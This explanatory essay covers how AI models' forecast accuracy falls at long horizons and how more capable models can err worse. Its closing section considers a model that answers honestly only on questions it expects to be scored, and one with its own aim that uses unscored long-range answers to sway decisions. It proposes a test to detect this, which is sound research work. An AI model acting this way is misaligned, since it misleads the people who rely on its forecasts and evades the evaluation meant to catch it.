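In *ForecastBench-Sim*, the average Brier score of nine models on yes-or-no questions worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead. At 210 turns, always answering 50% would have scored slightly better. Lee and colleagues also report that, in the longest-range forecasts of treasury size, about half of the outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have.

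Greater general ability can make such forecasts worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared models' scores on a general capability index with the accuracy of their forecasts of quantities. They measured accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. In Freeciv, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at 30 turns but −0.42 at 210 turns. They found the same pattern in several other series:

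| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a similar drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

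More capable models recognise accelerating growth and extend it further, so they make larger errors when growth stops. Scores for a single threshold can hide this. Suppose cases have risen to 100, and two models each give a 60% chance that they will exceed 100. Cases then fall to 50, so each model gets a Brier score of 0.36. If one model also gave a 10% chance of more than 1,000 cases and the other a 10% chance of more than 100,000, the second forecast is much worse despite having the same score. In Freeciv, more capable models did have better Brier scores at long range.

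The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because Merrill and colleagues gave the models unlabelled numbers in most of these tests and limited their reasoning. They also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth in them had stopped. But the measles data were not chosen this way, and models that reasoned at length showed an even stronger effect in Freeciv. Naming the country and start date reversed the correlation for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one Brazilian series, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

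Choosing a model for its short-range record could favour one that does worse at long range. A developer can measure part of this risk by training a model only on questions that resolve within three months, then testing it on questions that took a year to resolve. One year is still far short of several decades, however. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main encouraging study of 25-year forecasts concerns people, not AI.

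### Questions the model knows nobody will score

Transfer could also fail because the model distinguishes questions that someone will score from questions that nobody will. Suppose a developer trains a model with the Brier score on questions that all resolve within a year. The score rewards honest answers to these questions, but an answer about 2060 never earns a reward, so training gives the model no direct incentive to answer honestly. One model might use the same method at every horizon, while another is honest up to one year and overconfident beyond it. Both would get the same reward in training and the same results on every test with resolved questions.

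This can happen without deliberate deception. A model could learn separate habits for near and distant dates because training corrected only one of them. A model with an aim of its own could also use its answers to unscored questions to influence decisions without hurting its record.

None of the studies described here directly tests whether models behave differently on questions that look impossible to score, and the indirect evidence is mixed. OpenForecaster became more consistent on long-range questions after training on short-range ones, which suggests that it uses some of the same reasoning for both. But models' confidence also changes with irrelevant wording, so they could plausibly behave differently when a question looks impossible to score. The open-conjecture study can't settle the question, because the model had reason to expect that someone would check every attempt.

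A researcher could test, without waiting for outcomes, whether a model gives different probabilities when told that its answer will be scored. The model would answer the same long-range question in two separate conversations. One would state that someone will score the answer next month against a better-informed panel, and the other that nobody will ever score it. The probabilities should match apart from random variation, because the event is the same. A systematic gap would show that the model treats the two cases differently. Finding no gap would be less informative, since the model might ignore the statement and rely on other clues about scoring, such as the date in the question.
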